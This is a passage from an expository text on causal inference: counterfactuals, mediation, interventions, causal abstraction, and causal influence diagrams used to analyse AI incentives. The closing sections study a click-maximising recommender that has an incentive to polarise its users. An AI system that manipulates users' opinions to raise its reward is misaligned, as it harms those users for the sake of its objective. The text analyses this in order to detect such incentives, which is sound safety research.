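- At most 0.14 of that 0.19 can be users who clicked on the alternative, so at least 0.05 did not click. At the other extreme, all 0.19 did not click.

The probability is therefore between 0.05 / 0.36 ≈ 0.14 and 0.19 / 0.36 ≈ 0.53. If we do the calculation separately for engaged and unengaged users, the upper limit falls to 0.44.

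Our equations gave the lowest value that the data allow because the equations imply *monotonicity*, which here means that the post never deters a user who would have clicked on the alternative. An experiment can refute monotonicity by finding a group that clicks less when it sees the post, but it can't establish it. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats such assumptions and real trials as candidates in a single search for the best way to tighten a bound. The search can assign an infinite cost to quantities that no trial can measure, so the analyst has to decide openly whether to assume them.

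Stronger assumptions about the equations remove the uncertainty altogether. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) studies models in which the variables have a known causal order and each equation is monotonic in its own exogenous variable. Roughly, if the exogenous variables are also independent and the outcome is continuous, a patient whose outcome with the drug is at the 30th percentile among similar patients would also be at the 30th percentile without it. These assumptions exclude the xor model, where the drug reverses the patients' ranking.

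### Direct and indirect effects

Many questions on the third rung are about how a cause works. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) uses the example of exercise, which lowers cholesterol and so affects the risk of heart disease. Does exercise also protect the heart in other ways? Let X be exercise, M high cholesterol and Y heart disease, with the graph X → M → Y and a direct arrow X → Y.

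The *nested counterfactual* Y_{1,M_0} is the value Y would take if the person exercised but had the cholesterol level she would have had without exercise. For a change from no exercise to exercise,

- the *natural direct effect* is E[Y_{1,M_0}] − E[Y_0];
- the *natural indirect effect* is E[Y_{0,M_1}] − E[Y_0].

Researchers use these effects to study discrimination, and some definitions of an AI system's incentives build on them.

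Suppose that trials find high cholesterol in 60% of people who don't exercise and 20% of those who do. Further trials, which set both exercise and cholesterol, find these rates of heart disease:

| | Low cholesterol | High cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Exercise | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The usual calculation combines the rates in one row with the cholesterol levels from the other condition.

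- E[Y_0] = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38
- E[Y_1] = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12
- E[Y_{1,M_0}] = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16
- E[Y_{0,M_1}] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26

The direct effect is −0.22 and the indirect effect is −0.12. Their sum, −0.34, is larger in magnitude than the total effect of −0.26 because cholesterol does less harm to people who exercise. Bareinboim and colleagues define the indirect effect with exercise held at its new value, as E[Y_1] − E[Y_{1,M_0}]. This gives −0.04, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

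### The step that no trial can check

The calculation of E[Y_{1,M_0}] has three steps:

1. P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) = Σ_m P(Y_{1,m}=1, M_0=m). This holds in every SCM, and Correa and colleagues prove that one can "unnest" any nested counterfactual in the same way.
2. This equals Σ_m P(Y_{1,m}=1) P(M_0=m), provided that Y_{1,m} is independent of M_0.
3. This equals Σ_m P(Y=1 | do(X=1), do(M=m)) P(M=m | do(X=0)), which trials can measure.

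The second step is a *cross-world assumption* about how the heart disease a person would have if she exercised relates to the cholesterol she would have if she did not. No ordinary trial measures both in the same person.

The assumption can fail without any experiment detecting it. Suppose M_0, M_1 and Y without exercise are independent fair coins. In the *unlinked* model, Y with exercise is another independent fair coin. In the *linked* model, a person who exercises gets heart disease exactly when her cholesterol equals M_0, the level she would have had without exercise. A trial of exercise gives her the cholesterol level M_1, which matches M_0 half the time, so the disease rate is 0.5 at either level. It is also 0.5 if the trial sets her cholesterol. The two models therefore give the same results in every experiment. But Y_{1,M_0} is always 1 in the linked model, so the natural direct effect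 is 0.5 there and 0 in the unlinked model, while the formula gives 0 for both.

The linked model is artificial, but a less extreme version is easy to imagine. A gene might raise cholesterol only in people who don't exercise and strain the heart only in people who do. The gene would not make cholesterol and heart disease correlate within either group of a trial that assigns exercise.

### One world or several?

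Causal researchers disagree about whether to make such assumptions. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) compares two ways to read a graph with no hidden common causes. Pearl usually assumes that the exogenous variables in different equations are independent, which implies the cross-world independences too. Robins's 1986 model assumes independence only among potential outcomes in the same world. For the exercise graph, this means that X, M_x and Y_{x,m} are independent for each x and m. The linked model satisfies Robins's assumptions but violates Pearl's.

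For three binary variables with an arrow between every pair, the models under the two readings differ by 94 dimensions, and for four such variables they differ by 32,423. Robins's assumptions are enough to identify the ordinary effects of interventions, but not natural direct effects. Experiments can in principle test all of these assumptions, if an experimenter can observe the value a variable naturally takes and then change it an instant later.

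Richardson and Robins's *single-world intervention graphs* show these assumptions. To draw one, split the variable X into two nodes. The first, X, keeps the incoming arrows and represents the value that X would naturally take. The second, x, keeps the outgoing arrows and represents the value that the intervention sets. Then relabel everything downstream of x as a potential outcome. For the click model, the arrows are

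Z → X, Z → Y_x and x → Y_x.

The only path between X and Y_x runs through Z, so the two are independent given Z. The back-door formula follows:

P(Y_x=y) = Σ_z P(Y_x=y | z) P(z) = Σ_z P(Y_x=y | x, z) P(z) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The second equality uses the independence, and the third uses consistency. Shpitser and colleagues also use these graphs to restate the do-calculus as a *potential-outcome calculus*, which has a simpler third rule and can derive some equalities that do() can't express.

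By contrast, Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, put several worlds into one graph. Their *counterfactual calculus* has three rules:

- **Consistency.** If X takes the value x anyway, one may add or remove an intervention that sets it to x.
- **Independence.** One may add or remove a counterfactual observation if d-separation holds in the graph of several worlds.
- **Exclusion.** One may add or remove an intervention on a variable that has no remaining causal path to the outcome.

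They prove that these rules, with the axioms of probability, can derive every counterfactual that is identifiable from the graph and the available observational and experimental data. The independence rule permits the second step of the exercise calculation because the graph has no double-headed arrow between M and Y, which they take to mean that M and Y share no exogenous variable.

The two sides disagree about what a missing arrow means, not about the mathematics. Pearl's reading is reasonable if the analyst knows the mechanisms, as when an engineer knows that two programs use separate random number generators. If the only evidence for leaving out the arrow is that trials found no correlation, Robins's reading is safer, because the linked model would fit the same results.

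Without the cross-world assumption, the trials still put bounds on the natural direct effect. In the exercise example, P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) is the sum of two joint probabilities. The first is at most 0.1 and the second at most 0.2, since those are the disease rates with exercise, and both could be 0. The natural direct effect is therefore between −0.38 and −0.08. Because this whole range is negative, the trials show that exercise protects the heart in some way other than by lowering cholesterol.

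### Sampling a counterfactual directly

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that experimenters can collect data on some third-rung counterfactuals, though researchers had generally believed this was impossible for all of them. It builds on a 2015 procedure in which an experimenter records what someone is about to choose and then randomises what they do.

Suppose a casino has two slot machines, and a hidden factor draws each gambler to one of them. The casino knows this factor and lets only the other machine pay out, so gamblers who follow their inclination always lose. If half the gamblers are drawn to each machine, a randomised trial finds that each machine pays out half the time, which gives no reason to prefer either. Recording each gambler's inclination before randomising shows that going against it always wins. In its own motivating examples, *Counterfactual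 Realizability* proves that a counterfactual strategy does better than strategies based on observation or ordinary experiments.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a related operation that changes the value some of a variable's children receive while the others receive the original value. On the platform whose recommender selects a post, the selection affects what the app displays and also triggers a notification. An engineer could send the alternative to the display system and the post to the notification system. The resulting clicks would be direct samples of Y_{1,M_0}, with no need for a cross-world assumption. Doing the same with exercise would require a way to exercise that benefits the heart without changing cholesterol.

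A counterfactual distribution is *realisable* if physical operations can produce samples from it that preserve the dependence between different counterfactuals for the same unit. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the theory of identification and bounds to such data. But the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1 is not realisable, because sampling it would mean running the equation for Y twice on the same patient, with the same U. Even experiments that produce counterfactual data therefore can't distinguish the inert model from the xor model.

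## When does a change made to a real system count as an intervention on a variable?

The do-operator replaces one equation in the model and leaves the others unchanged. To apply it to a real action, such as changing a diet, handing out pills or retraining software, someone has to decide which variable the action sets, and a wrong choice can make a correct calculation useless.

### One total, two diets

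Doctors once thought that total cholesterol, the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), was an important cause of heart disease. Researchers assigned patients to diets that changed the total. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) recounts that some trials found that a higher total led to more heart disease, while others found that it led to less. The current consensus is that LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it, so two diets that raise the total equally can have opposite effects, depending on whether they raise LDL or HDL. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who used this example, call such a manipulation *ambiguous*.

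Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, put stylised numbers on it. Each variable is a score with an average of 0, LDL and HDL vary independently with variance 1, and

heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

Among people whose total is 1, LDL and HDL are each 0.5 on average, so the average heart disease score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model with the graph total → heart disease, fitted to these data, therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 raises heart disease by 0.5. But a diet that adds 1 to everyone's LDL raises heart disease by 2, and a diet that adds 1 to everyone's HDL lowers it by 1.

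The diets change more than the total. They also change how heart disease depends on it:

| Diet | Average heart disease among people with total t |
|---|---|
| Usual | t/2 |
| Adds 1 to LDL | t/2 + 1.5 |
| Adds 1 to HDL | t/2 − 1.5 |

The assumption of *modularity*, which economists call autonomy, therefore holds for these diets in the model with LDL and HDL but fails in the model with only total cholesterol.

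### Woodward's criteria and Dawid's regimes

The philosopher James Woodward gives the best-known criteria for an intervention. Roughly, a factor I intervenes on X with respect to an outcome Y if

1. I causes X;
2. I overrides the usual causes of X;
3. I affects Y only by way of X, if at all;
4. I is independent of anything else that affects Y by a route that avoids X.

A coin flip that decides who takes a pill meets these criteria if everyone complies and the flip has no other effect on health. The diet that adds LDL violates the third criterion because it affects the heart through LDL, not through total cholesterol. Read strictly, this criterion excludes every diet, since a diet can change the total only by changing a component. Woodward later relaxed the criteria for variables that are made up of other variables. The relaxed criteria allow interventions on total cholesterol, but they also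 bring back the ambiguity.

The criteria are themselves causal. To check the first, that I causes X, a researcher seems to need an intervention on I, which must be checked in the same way, and so on without end. Jørgensen and colleagues report that Michael Baumgartner and Isabelle Drouet have argued that interventionist grounds alone can never justify treating something as an intervention. This is a serious objection to using the criteria as a test that assumes no prior causal knowledge. It matters less if the criteria are meant to clarify what a causal claim commits someone to, which is how Woodward presents them.

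Philip Dawid, who objected to untestable counterfactuals, offers an alternative based on decision theory. The analyst lists the *regimes* under which data might arise, such as the three diets in the table, and treats the choice of regime as a decision rather than a random event. A causal assumption is then the claim that some distribution is the same in every listed regime. The distribution of heart disease given total cholesterol differs between the three diets, so the assumption fails for total cholesterol. The distribution given LDL and HDL is the same in all three, so an analyst can use it to predict the effect of each diet. This approach does not require a general definition of an intervention or the assumption that every variable can be set, but its causal assumptions cover only the listed regimes.

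### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Total cholesterol fails because it merges two variables that have different effects. Other totals work well, and the theory of *causal abstraction* makes the difference exact. Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model an *exact transformation* of a detailed one if there are two maps:

- τ, which turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse model;
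- ω, which turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse model.

For every allowed intervention i, the maps must satisfy

τ(P_detailed^do(i)) = P_coarse^do(ω(i)).

Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result (the left side) must give the same distribution as summarising the intervention first and then carrying it out on the coarse model (the right side). Every coarse intervention also needs a detailed counterpart. If one detailed intervention extends another by setting more variables, its coarse counterpart must extend the other's coarse counterpart or be identical to it.

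Suppose a firm spends W₁ and W₂ on adverts on two websites, and its sales in two towns are

- Z₁ = 2W₁ + W₂ + F₁
- Z₂ = W₁ + 2W₂ + F₂

where F₁ and F₂ are noise with an average of 0. Let τ add up the spending to give W and the sales to give Z. The coarse model is then Z = 3W + F, with F = F₁ + F₂. If the firm sets its spending to 4 and 0, average sales are 8 and 4, a total of 12. If it sets its spending to 1 and 3, they are 5 and 7, which is also 12. The coarse model gives 3 × 4 = 12 for both. This works because a unit of spending adds 3 to total sales on either website. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for averages in linear models.

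For cholesterol, the corresponding effects are 2 for LDL and −1 for HDL. Setting LDL to 1 and HDL to 0 makes the total 1, and so does setting LDL to 0 and HDL to 1. Both interventions must therefore map to do(total = 1), but average heart disease is 2 after the first and −1 after the second. No single distribution has both averages, so no coarse model can reproduce both results, whatever its equations.

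If the firm sets only W₁, total spending still varies with W₂, so this intervention has no counterpart in the coarse model, and the definition lets the modeller exclude it. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that excluding too many interventions can hide differences between models. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in another the two variables are unrelated. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other. The choice of probabilities can also hide differences, since two entirely unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if each has only one exogenous state with positive probability and neither allows any intervention.

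Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to agree for every probability distribution over the exogenous states. They also derive ω from τ, so that a detailed intervention corresponds to the coarse intervention that leaves exactly the same coarse states possible, and call the result a *τ-abstraction*. It is *strong* if every intervention on the coarse model has a detailed counterpart and the models agree on all interventions that τ can translate. It is *constructive* if each coarse variable also summarises its own separate group of detailed variables, as in the advertising example. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, under minor technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are not.

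Testing these definitions requires both a detailed and a coarse model, and in practice an analyst often has neither. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, group the detailed variables, group their values, and train neural networks to act as the equations of the coarse model, using limited data and some knowledge of the causal structure. One of their examples merges the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a restaurant dish into calories, using the formula 4C + 9F + 4P for amounts in grams, so 20 grams of fat count the same as 45 grams of carbohydrate. If the two affect body mass differently, calories have the same defect as total cholesterol, and a closer fit to the calorie data would not fix it.

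### Protecting a model from refutation

The LDL diet raises heart disease by 2, not by the 0.5 that the total-cholesterol model predicts. A defender of the model can reply that the diet also changed the equation for heart disease, so it was not an intervention on the total alone. On this view, only diets that add equally to LDL and HDL count as interventions on the total. A diet that adds 0.5 to each does raise heart disease by 0.5, so the model passes every test that the defender accepts.

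Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again, and this time A keeps its old distribution, which Sofia takes as proof that she was right. But if an action counts as setting B only when A's distribution stays the same, her prediction is true by definition, and would be true even if B caused A.

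They then prove that this is hard to avoid. An *interpretation* is a rule that determines which actions count as which interventions. Four requirements seem reasonable:

1. If an action produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
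4. An action that creates a dependence forbidden by the graph does not count as an intervention.

Any interpretation that meets all four requirements is circular, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By requirement 4, its results fit the graph, so the model predicts exactly those results for some intervention b, perhaps a soft one that changes every mechanism at once. By requirement 1, the action also counts as b, and by requirement 3, it still counts as d when b is considered. By requirement 2, the model must predict the same results for d as for b, so its prediction for d was correct. Every model that fits the observational data therefore passes every experiment.

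The remedy is to drop one of the requirements and state which interpretation is being used. One option is to count only interventions that cut a variable off from its parents. Another is to count an action as an intervention on X whenever it gives X the required new distribution, even if it also changes other mechanisms. Under either interpretation, the LDL diet counts as raising the total by 1, and the result refutes the model. Under the second, no causal model of these two variables is valid, because reversing the arrow doesn't help. A model with the graph heart disease → total, fitted to the same data, predicts that raising heart disease by 1 raises the total by 1/6, but a diet that adds 0.5 to LDL raises heart disease by 1 and the total by 0.5.

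These rules can be too strict, because a single action that disturbs two mechanisms may refute an otherwise useful model. A third option counts only the simplest action that achieves the required change as an intervention. If a study pays people to smoke and they also take up exercise to compensate, their behaviour doesn't count as an intervention on smoking, because smoking without taking up exercise would be simpler.

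This option needs a measure of simplicity from outside the model, and whether the model is right can depend on which measure is used. Suppose a player can move to any of three squares on the left, where the nearest has a penalty and the other two have rewards. A model predicts that going left earns a reward two thirds of the time. The model is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick a square at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the player then always gets the penalty.

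The protocol of an ordinary drug trial specifies in advance what counts as giving the drug, so the theorem is less of a problem there than it may appear. It is a greater problem where no such convention exists. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest, which developers might attempt by training it on human ratings or on a written set of principles. Nothing specifies whether these count as the same intervention, or which other traits may change along the way.

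In causal abstraction, the map ω translates detailed interventions into coarse ones, but someone must still decide which real actions count as the detailed ones. An even more detailed model would only postpone that decision. Artificial neural networks are an exception, because a computer carries out their equations literally and an experimenter can overwrite a single value.

### Variables linked by definition

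Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL by definition, so they do not cause it in the way that they affect heart disease. Nobody could set the total to 1 while holding both components at 0. A causal graph has no good way to show this. If it contains the arrows LDL → total ← HDL, it permits the impossible intervention of changing the total while leaving both components alone. If it omits the arrows, it shows no causal connection between the total and LDL, even though they are correlated. This violates the *causal Markov assumption*, which states that, without hidden common causes, a variable is independent of its non-effects given its immediate causes. Spirtes lists this among the two main assumptions of causal inference with graphs in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*.

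Two variables can also be linked by definition when neither is part of the other. Beckers and Halpern consider an image of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, where one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so making the whole upper half black forces the second count to be at least 2,500. A modeller could allow only interventions that set both counts together, to compatible values, or replace them with a single count of the black pixels in the two halves combined.

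Goals raise the same problem. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. Giving each agent's utility its own node would suggest that someone could change one utility without changing the other, but both depend on the number of bicycles by definition. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) therefore treats a utility as a function of the variables in the graph rather than as a separate node.

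Scott Garrabrant and colleagues go further and replace the graph with *factored space models*, published in 2024. These models start with a set of independent factors. Every variable is a function of the factors, and its *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. In the cholesterol example, let U_L, U_H and U_D be the exogenous influences on LDL, HDL and heart disease.

| Variable | History |
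|---|---|
| LDL | U_L |
| HDL | U_H |
| Total cholesterol | U_L, U_H |
| Heart disease | U_L, U_H, U_D |

Two variables are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors exactly when their histories share no factor. The histories of LDL and HDL share none, but the history of total cholesterol overlaps with both. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to independence given a third variable, which generalises d-separation to variables linked by definition. Histories also order the variables, with one coming before another if its history is part of the other's, so LDL comes before total cholesterol, and total cholesterol comes before heart disease.

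The total can therefore appear alongside its components without an arrow that misdescribes their relation. But the histories do not determine what raising the total by 1 means, because someone could do it by changing U_L, which raises heart disease by 2, or by changing U_H, which lowers heart disease by 1.

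## What does an AI system's objective give it reason to observe, respond to or control?

In the social media model, the platform followed a fixed rule for choosing who saw the post, but training a recommender to get clicks keeps changing its rule to raise the click rate. To predict where training will lead, we can delete the equation for the post and ask which replacement would produce the most clicks.

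### Leaving an equation blank

*Influence diagrams* leave the decision open in this way. Decision analysts developed them in the 1970s to help people make better choices, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training makes it good at its objective.

A *causal influence diagram* (CID) is a causal graph without loops that has three kinds of node:

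- **decision nodes**, whose values the agent chooses;
- **utility nodes**, which have no outgoing arrows and whose expected sum the agent maximises;
- **structure nodes**, which are all the others.

An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before deciding.

A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM) adds an equation for every node except the decisions, and a probability distribution over exogenous variables that are independent of one another. Philip Dawid proposed an early version in 2002. The missing equation for a decision D is the agent's *policy*,

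D = π(observations, E_D),

where the exogenous variable E_D allows the agent to randomise. Filling in the policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, so interventions and counterfactuals are defined as before. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy gives a higher expected total utility.

In the click model, the post X is the decision, engagement Z is an observation and the click Y is the utility. The platform's original rule is one policy. The optimal policy is to show everyone the post, because seeing it makes both engaged and unengaged users more likely to click.

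The main results are for CIDs with a single decision. These diagrams cover most supervised learning, and longer tasks if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) places SCIMs in a line of work that began with multi-agent diagrams that combined causal graphs with game theory.

### What is worth observing

Everitt and colleagues' first example is a university that uses a model to predict new students' grades:

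race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

high school → predicted grade ← gender

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The model's inputs include each applicant's high school and gender but not their race. In this imaginary cohort, race affects which school people attend, and gender has no effect on grades.

A variable has *value of information* if observing it lets the agent achieve a higher expected utility. Suppose a model predicts whether applicants will get high grades, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Half the applicants went to school A, where 80% go on to get high grades, and half to school B, where 30% do. With the school as an input, the model can predict "high" for A and "low" for B, and is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75 of the time. Without it, the best strategy is to predict "high" for everyone,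 which is right 0.55 of the time. Observing the school therefore raises expected utility by 0.20.

We can often tell from the graph alone that a variable has no value of information. We first add an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already. The graph *admits* value of information for the variable if and only if the decision and the other observations do not d-separate the variable from the utility nodes downstream of the decision.

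- **Gender.** One path to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, which blocks it. The other runs gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy, and the high school blocks it. Gender has no value of information.
- **High school.** Nothing blocks the path high school → education → grade → accuracy, so the graph admits value of information.

In the first case, the agent can ignore a variable that is independent of utility given the decision and the other observations, because the best decision is the same whatever value the variable takes.

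This criterion is *sound and complete*, in the sense explained in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024). A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. The criterion can therefore show that a particular model lacks an incentive, but not that the model has one. For instance, the graph of the click model admits value of information for engagement, but engagement has none in that model because the best policy is to show everyone the post.

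That example also shows why completeness needs its own proof. Engagement affects clicks without affecting the best decision, so it isn't enough to show that a variable and the utility are dependent. Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the agent needs the information. A simple case has the graph

X ← S → C ← T → U ← D,

where the agent observes X and C. Let S and T be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, with X = S, C = S × T and U = T × D. The agent should match T, but neither X nor C reveals T by itself. Together they do, because X × C = S × S × T = T. With both observations the agent can always earn 1, and without X it can expect only 0.

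### What a decision responds to

Race has no value of information for the grade predictor, because observing it would not make the predictions more accurate when the school is already an input, but race can still affect the predictions.

A policy *responds* to a variable if, for some values of the exogenous variables, some intervention on that variable would change the decision. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. The graphical criterion uses a reduced graph, which omits the arrows into the decision from all observations that are useless by the previous test. The original graph admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from that variable to the decision.

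For the grade predictor, this deletes the arrow from gender but leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade. Suppose an applicant went to school B but would have gone to school A had her race been different. With the numbers above, the only optimal policy predicts "low" for her but would have predicted "high" in that other case. Race therefore has a response incentive, although it is not an input to the model.

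The criterion is sound because some optimal policy does not depend on the useless observations. Under that policy, a variable with no remaining path to the decision cannot affect it. Completeness follows from the same kind of construction as before, in which the agent needs a signal that the variable can alter.

Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. A shutdown button should have one. A person's race usually should not, and here the concept matches an existing definition of fairness. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute A if, for every decision d, every set of observations o, and any two values a and a' of the attribute,

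P(D_{A=a'} = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a).

Everitt and colleagues consider the condition that, among people with the same observations and the same attribute A, changing A would not change the distribution of decisions. They prove that *all* optimal policies violate this condition if and only if A has a response incentive.

The theorem separates unfairness that the objective rewards from unfairness that is only possible. The grade predictor could treat men and women differently, since gender is one of its inputs, but doing so would not make it more accurate. However, the absence of a response incentive guarantees only that *some* optimal policy is fair. If exactly half of school B's students got high grades, a model that predicted "high" for the men from school B and "low" for the women would be as accurate as any other, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to avoid such a model.

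Two disputes about the definition also affect the result. Someone who accepts Rubin's restriction to treatments an experimenter could assign will ask what it means to intervene on race. Some people also dispute that every effect of a sensitive attribute is unfair. Carey cites Silvia Chiappa's discussion of admissions at Berkeley, where women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa argues that an effect of gender through applicants' own choice of department is not unfair on the college's part.

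If the university stops showing the model the high school, no path from race to the prediction remains, so the response incentive disappears. But race now has value of information, because the high school no longer blocks the path from race to accuracy. If another field on the application form revealed race, an accurate predictor would use that field.

### What would be worth controlling

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could raise its expected utility by choosing that variable's equation as well as its own policy. If the grade predictor could decide which school each applicant attends, it could send them all to school A, always predict "high" and be right 80% of the time instead of 75%.

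The graph admits value of control for a variable if and only if a directed path leads from it to a utility node after we delete the useless observations. Along such a path, the variable may affect utility directly, or it may affect how much the agent knows. For example, suppose a sensor shows X × S, where S is the state that the agent has to match and X is stuck at 0. Setting X to 1 would make the sensor show S. A variable has no value of control if its only path to utility runs through an observation that the agent can ignore.

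The three criteria give different results for the grade predictor:

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | no | no | no |
| Race | no | possible | possible |
| High school | possible | possible | possible |
| Education | possible | no | possible |

The last column is a poor guide to what the model will do, because the model's predictions can't change anyone's race or schooling. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with two other examples. A chess program would benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way to do so. A pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude, even if the altimeter is broken beyond repair. Value of control and value of information describe what an agent would benefit from controlling or observing, whether or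 not it is able to.

### What the decision can control

Everitt and colleagues' second example is a recommender that maximises clicks and might polarise its users to get them. In a simple version, the decision D is whether to show political or apolitical posts, O is whether the user becomes polarised, and U is the number of clicks. The graph is D → O → U, and also has a direct arrow D → U.

An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X is present if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

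E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent has observed. On the left, the agent still makes its optimal decision, but X takes the value it would have had under d. The difference between the two sides is the part of the decision's effect that passes through X, which is a natural indirect effect.

Suppose that political posts polarise a user with probability 0.7 and apolitical posts with probability 0.1, and that expected clicks are:

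| | Polarised | Not polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Apolitical posts | 0.6 | 0.5 |

- Political posts earn 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.
- Apolitical posts earn 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51.
- Political posts would earn 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45 if users' opinions were what apolitical posts would have produced.

The optimal policy is to show political posts. Since 0.45 differs from 0.75, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. 0.45 is also less than 0.51, so political posts are the better choice only because they polarise people.

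The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision doesn't affect X, then X_d is the value X has anyway, and by the rule of composition, forcing X to take that value changes nothing. If X doesn't affect utility, changing X doesn't change utility either. Conversely, if such a path exists, suppose each variable on it copies the one before, so that U = D, with D equal to 0 or 1. The optimal decision, D = 1, gives a utility of 1, but the utility would be 0 if X took the value it has under D = 0. In the recommender's graph, users' original opinions might have value of control, but they can't have an instrumental control incentive, because the posts come later and can't affect them.

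These definitions identify whether an incentive is present but don't measure its strength. For example, if political posts polarised users with probability 0.101, apolitical posts would be optimal. Giving users the opinions that political posts would have produced would raise the clicks on apolitical posts from 0.51 to 0.5101. Even this small increase would be enough for an instrumental control incentive.

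Measuring the strength of the incentive is harder than finding a path, because the 0.45 figure, like the natural direct effect of exercise, depends on a cross-world assumption. A SCIM builds in that assumption by making its exogenous variables independent. Carey points out that the definition of a response incentive also compares different worlds, and that measuring these incentives from data will require either independence assumptions or new definitions.

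This example doesn't need the cross-world assumption, because bounds on the figure are enough. Suppose each user clicks at most once, and trials that set both posts and opinions confirm the table. Apolitical posts would polarise 10% of users, and anywhere from none to all of these would click on a political post once polarised. Of all users, 40% would click on a political post if they were not polarised. Apolitical posts would polarise at most a quarter of this group, so the other users in it make up between 30% and 40% of all users. Adding the two ranges puts the figure between 0.30 and 0.50. Even the upper limit is below 0.51, so political posts are better only because of polarisation.

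### Is it trying to?

Despite the name, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on X without benefiting from its influence on X. The definition requires only that the influence make a difference. Suppose polarised users clicked less on political posts, with 0.6 expected clicks instead of 0.9, and all users gave apolitical posts 0.5. Political posts would still be optimal, with 0.69 expected clicks, but they would get 0.87 if they polarised no more users than apolitical posts do. The recommender would therefore have an instrumental control incentive on opinion even though polarisation would reduce its clicks.

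Definitions of *intent* try to be more specific, and Carey compares two of them. Both assume that the model represents what the agent believes.

- The older test, from Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, asks whether the rejected option would have done as well as the chosen one if it had produced the same opinions. With the original numbers, apolitical posts would then earn 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. This is less than 0.75, so the recommender does not intend to influence opinion.
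- Carey's own test asks whether the chosen option would have done as badly as the rejected one if it had produced the rejected one's opinions. Political posts would then earn 0.45, which is less than 0.51, so the recommender does intend to influence opinion.

The tests give different results because polarisation helps the recommender meet its objective mainly when combined with political posts. The second result seems closer to what people worry about, since without polarisation the recommender would have chosen differently.

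None of these concepts covers side effects. If late-night scrolling tires users but tiredness doesn't affect clicks, there is no instrumental control incentive on tiredness, even if every optimal policy tires users. For such cases, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from its value under a chosen baseline policy. The graph admits an impact incentive if the decision affects both that variable and some utility node.

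### Where the diagram comes from

All four criteria assume that the graph is correct. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know much of the graph, because they choose what the system observes and how to score it. Those choices determine the arrows into the decision and the utility, but whether posts polarise people is an empirical question.

Observing the system under different policies may not answer such questions. Suppose a variable X always copies the decision D. The equations U = X + D and U = 2D then give the same results under every policy, but only the first puts an arrow from X to U, so only the first creates an instrumental control incentive on X. Telling them apart requires changing X without changing D.

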